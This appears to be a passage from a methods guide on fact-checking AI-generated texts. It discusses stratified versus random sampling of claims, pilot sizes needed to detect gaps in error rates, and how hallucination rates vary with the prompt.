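Splitting the checks equally across the groups gives an estimate at least as good as one from a random sample, whether or not the published pattern holds. Concentrating the checks in one group finds eight more errors if the pattern holds and eight fewer if it is reversed, and it makes the estimate worse in both cases. The pattern can reverse, as it did for normal X-rays and for citation problems.

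A pilot can protect against a reversal, but the number of claims it needs depends on the size of the gap. The next table gives the approximate number of claims needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, assuming the claims are independent.

| Gap | Claims needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Group totals against other numbers (55% and 5% wrong) | 15 |
| The two groups in the example above (30% and 10%) | 60 |
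| Last fifth of a summary against the rest (40% and 29%) | 280 |
| Two groups in a very accurate text (3% and 1%) | 770 |

Large gaps make stratifying worthwhile, and confirming them takes relatively few claims. A checker would need 560 claims to confirm the gap for the last fifth of a summary, and stratifying on it would reduce variance by only about 1%. For most error-prone texts, a pilot of a few dozen claims per group is therefore the better choice, since any gap too small for it to detect is unlikely to matter much.

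The argument is weaker for accurate texts. In the investment memos, the automatic check refuted fewer than 2% of claims, so a pilot of 60 claims would probably contain one error or none. Published patterns may then be the only guide, and the safest way to use them is to spread the checks across groups in proportion to their size.

A checker can also combine the two approaches by taking the groups from published studies and the error rates from the pilot. The pilot claims can then count towards the final estimate, because the checker defined the groups before seeing any errors. A checker who searches the pilot for new groups needs fresh claims to test them, because about one in 20 groups that don't differ from the rest will look significantly different by chance at the 5% level.

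The pilot's error rates apply only to the setup that produced the texts. In the rehabilitation notes, the rate of hallucinated phrases varied more than tenfold between prompts, so changing the prompt can require a new pilot, just as changing the model does.
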